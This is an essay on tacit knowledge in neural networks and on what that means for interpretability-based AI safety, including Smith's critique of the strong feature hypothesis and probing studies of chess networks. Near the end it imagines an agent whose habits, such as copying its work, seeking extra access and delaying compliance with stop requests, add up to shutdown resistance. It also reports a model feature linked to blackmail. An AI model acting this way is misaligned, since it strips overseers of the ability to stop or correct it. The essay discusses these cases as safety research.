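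Philosophers disagree about whether tacit representations count as representations. Spitzer argues that they do, using Fred Dretske's account, on which a representation must carry information about something and have the function of doing so. The calculator's circuits carry information about how to add, and engineers gave them that function. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, is stricter and denies that a program knows a rule merely because it executes it. A rubber band, for example, obeys the rule "if pulled, then stretch" without knowing it. Spitzer and Cummins both accept that a system can contain information that no symbol in it expresses, which is all the argument about features requires.

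### The regress of rules

Dennett's view builds on an argument by Gilbert Ryle, which Hertzberg (2023) restates in terms of instructions in *Acting Automatically*. If instructions guided every skilled act, applying them would require further instructions, because applying instructions is itself a skill, and so on without end. So some skills must work without instructions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle himself said that knowing how is logically prior to knowing that.

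Smith applies the regress to chess. Suppose a program has an inner copy of the board and an inner sentence describing how knights move. To find a legal move, it has to apply the sentence to the inner board, which is more or less the same problem as applying it to the real one. Adding a second sentence about how to apply the first would only repeat the problem. At some point, circuits must produce legal knight moves without consulting a sentence.

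Even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, the best-known defenders of explicit representation, allowed some processes to be hardwired. They held that thinking consists of operations on symbols, but Steiner notes that they let the rules for these operations end in hardwired processes. Fodor's slogan was "No intentional causation without explicit representation". On this view, a belief or desire must be present as a symbol whenever it causes an action, but the processes that operate on the symbol need not be explicitly represented.

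The regress therefore proves that some knowledge must be tacit, but it doesn't establish which knowledge. A network could represent a goal explicitly and have only tacit knowledge of how to pursue it. Safety researchers care most about goals, plans and beliefs, which are the states Fodor thought had to be explicit. Only evidence about a particular network can settle whether it represents these states explicitly.

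### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith criticized what he calls the strong feature hypothesis, which says that a large enough catalogue of directions, each with a meaning people can understand in isolation, would completely describe a network's computation. Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders himself, doubted that many colleagues would defend the hypothesis in full, but he thought their research plans relied on it.

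One example is the argument for training ever larger SAE dictionaries. Language models can recall many facts for which no SAE has found a latent, and researchers have inferred that a great many latents are still missing. That inference holds only if a model needs a separate direction for each fact it knows. The weights might instead produce the right words when someone asks, without a direction dedicated to that fact.

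Smith also objects that naming a feature can postpone an explanation. If we say that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we have described only the format in which the model stores the result. The feature might merely detect letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar, and we have to examine the computation that leads to it to find out which. Smith suggests that circuits may be the primary objects, and that features may sometimes be a residue they leave behind.

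In a later review of his own essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident, and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He thought interpretability researchers had largely moved away from the view. He also came to think the regress had probably always defeated any version that assumes understandable features. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. He found the hypothesis more defensible when it makes no claim about whether people can understand the directions, but he remained sceptical of that version too.

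The regress may be less damaging than Smith came to believe, because later layers only have to respond appropriately to a feature, as the last step of the modular-addition network responds to the angle of the sum. The feature itself does not have to understand anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, philosophers who disagree about how meaning influences thought agree that there is no homunculus, or little person in the head, who interprets the mental language. But this reply relies on what later layers do with the feature, which a catalogue of features leaves out, so the regress does refute the claim that a catalogue alone could be a complete description.

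### Four ways to bring the queen out early

In an earlier example from Dennett, the designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing like that thought was explicitly represented in the rival program. Dennett called such tendencies emergent "in an entirely innocent way". The designer's description, like a good macroscopic variable, allows predictions without the underlying detail.

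Cummins worked out several ways in which a program could acquire this habit:

| Source of the habit | How it brings out the queen |
|---|---|
| A goal that the program constructs | A general rule sets the goal of deploying the highest-rated piece, which early in the game is the queen |
| The order of steps | The program considers weaker pieces first and turns to the queen if no move is aggressive enough, as often happens early on |
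| The opponents | The program's tactics for controlling the centre are poor, and good opponents exploit them until only the queen can protect the knights |
| An instruction | The program executes the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" |

In the first case the program represents the goal, but only while it is playing. Someone who read the code and found no mention of bringing the queen out early could wrongly conclude that the goal was tacit. The same mistake is possible with networks, because a representation may appear only in the activations for certain inputs.

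In the other three cases, the program never represents the goal. Even when it executes an instruction about the queen, Cummins would not say it believes the queen should come out early, because it cannot use the instruction as a premise in its reasoning or check it against evidence. When the opponents cause the queen to come out early, the goal of drawing it out is theirs.

All four programs might play alike in ordinary games, but they would respond differently to changes. Overwriting the goal would stop the first from bringing its queen out early, and changing the order in which the second considers the pieces could stop it too. The third might keep its queen at home against weak opponents, so a tester who played badly might never discover the habit. The term "tacit" therefore describes only what a system lacks, and an explanation still has to identify the mechanism.

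### What chess networks represent

AlphaZero's search runs in ordinary code outside its network, which weakens Smith's example. We would not expect the network to represent reasons that arise only in the search, so we learn little about networks from their absence. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, and he offers AlphaZero only as a particularly clear proof that tacit computation is possible. Evidence about networks has to come from what a chess network represents without the search.

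In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. It was a good test because AlphaZero had never seen a human game and so could not have learned the concepts by imitation. The concepts ranged from simple ones, like whether a player has a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop), to mobility and the overall evaluation of a position. Many already existed as formulas in conventional chess programs, so the researchers could label many positions automatically.

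The researchers trained sparse linear probes, which use only some of the neurons, for every concept at every block of layers and at many points during the network's training. They could predict many concepts more accurately from the internal activations than from the network's input, so the network, and not just the probes, had evidently done part of the computation. A second training run produced very similar results. But the predictions were usually imperfect, so the network's knowledge did not exactly match the human concepts.

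McGrath and colleagues also tried to use the human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. Early in training, the best predictor was material, meaning the pieces each side has left. King safety and mobility became important only much later. If the network relies on king safety, part of the reason for rejecting move B in the example above would be explicit. A representation of the exposed king could lower the estimates for lines 2, 3 and 4, and only the fact that all three share this weakness would remain tacit. However, McGrath and colleagues stress that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

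In a 2024 study, Jenner and colleagues intervened on the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They ran the network without the program's search. The network is a transformer that treats each square much as a language model treats a token, so the researchers could change the activations for one square at a time. Activations on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually strong effect on the network's choice of next move. Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

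The network had learned to do some of the looking ahead itself, rather than leaving it all to the search, and it represented the results explicitly. Cruz extended the work in 2025 and found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play. How far it looked ahead varied greatly between positions. These studies show that the network represents some future moves explicitly, but not that it represents every reason for its choice, since it may also rely on many small heuristics that do not form a plan.

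### Failed searches for a feature

Knowledge that looks tacit may only be unfamiliar. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to extract chess concepts from AlphaZero without starting from human ones. The researchers first showed that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack. They then used its training history to select complex positions and extracted new concepts. They gave four of the world's top grandmasters example positions to study for each concept, to find out whether people could understand and apply it. The researchers present the work as a first step towards learning from superhuman systems.

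This partly supports the reply that researchers can make much apparently tacit knowledge explicit. The method found only some of the possible concepts, and a single plan may involve several of them. The grandmasters also studied examples rather than definitions. A player can learn from examples to recognise a kind of position without being able to say what the positions have in common, so some of the knowledge may have stayed tacit when the players learned it from the program.

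A failed search is also weak evidence that a feature does not exist. If Gurnee and colleagues had stopped after their first attempt to explain Claude's line breaks, they might have concluded that the model's knowledge of the line width was tacit, even though the model represents the width explicitly on line-break tokens.

Researchers can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Sutter and colleagues showed that a researcher who is sure some piece of knowledge must be explicit somewhere can almost always find it with a flexible enough map. Claims that knowledge is or isn't explicit can't be tested until researchers say what format they would count as explicit, such as a direction that a later layer uses.

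When a reader asked how to test the strong hypothesis experimentally, Smith suggested looking for structures that clearly serve some function but do not fit the model of one-dimensional features, such as the weekday circles. But a broader definition of a feature can include the circles, as Olah's reading of them shows. Smith also thought that stronger versions of the hypothesis imply that large enough SAEs will converge on one set of features, and he knew of no evidence that they do. Peng and colleagues have since found that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. Even complete convergence would not show how much of the network's knowledge is tacit, since a dictionary for the modular-addition network could be perfectly stable and still contain no entry for the trigonometric rule.

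Researchers have good evidence that knowledge is tacit when they can explain a skill completely and no component represents that knowledge. Such an explanation is possible for a calculator and nearly possible for modular addition. Researchers rarely have one for something as broad as a goal in a large language model, so the claim that the goal is tacit remains a hypothesis about a mechanism not yet described.

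### Safety by listing every feature

Smith was worried about enumerative safety, a proposal that Elhage and colleagues raised in "Toy Models of Superposition". Researchers would list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. If the list were complete and contained nothing dangerous, they would have a strong guarantee about the model, including its behaviour in untested situations. This works only if every dangerous property has its own entry in the list, and a tacit goal would not have one.

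Animals show that a system can pursue a goal effectively without representing it. Smith points out that many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, but do so through many separate behaviours. Spitzer describes a case that the philosopher Andy Clark took from research on crickets. A female cricket's tracheal tube is built to transmit songs of her species' frequency, and each burst of a male's song sets off a brief movement towards him. The song repeats, so she corrects her course as she goes. She needs no model of her surroundings, although she seems to recognise the song, work out where it comes from and plan a route.

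Something similar could happen in an AI agent that saves copies of its work in several places, asks for more access whenever a task stalls, and finishes what it is doing before it obeys a request to stop. Each habit might have its own feature, and a reviewer could reasonably approve all three. Together they could make the agent hard to shut down, although it has no feature for avoiding shutdown. The reviewer would have to consider how the habits combine, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of habits.

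Checking the entries one by one would be difficult even if every goal were explicit. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. The first hides from regulators that a model can write malware, the second suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. A search for deceptive mechanisms might flag all three, but only the first should clearly be removed. The circuits differ in whom they affect and whether those people have a right to the information, which a description of the feature alone may not reveal.

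Some methods depend less on explicit goals. On a standard philosophical definition, deception means intentionally causing a false belief, so searching for it directly would require finding something like an intention inside the model. Many lie detectors instead look for a mismatch between what a model represents as true and what it outputs. This could work even if the tendency to mislead were tacit, as long as the beliefs were explicit. But Williams and colleagues report an argument by the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to guide its behaviour. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones does not show that the model uses the detected state in this way.

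Smith distinguishes between finding examples of worrying behaviour and guaranteeing that there are none, and he does not conclude that looking for features is useless. The direction for desperation that made Claude more likely to commit blackmail is valuable evidence about that model, whether or not other tendencies are tacit. Tacit goals undermine only the guarantee, because a model with such goals could pass every check on the list and still behave dangerously.

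Researchers can look for tacit goals by starting from behaviour and working inwards. Williams and colleagues recommend mapping unexpected behaviour in edge cases and how it breaks down, then using the results to narrow down the possible mechanisms. For the program that brings out its queen, this would mean playing it against opponents of different strengths before examining its internals. If the habit disappeared against weak players, the explanation would probably involve the opponents' moves as well as the program, so a list of the program's parts could not explain the habit on its own.
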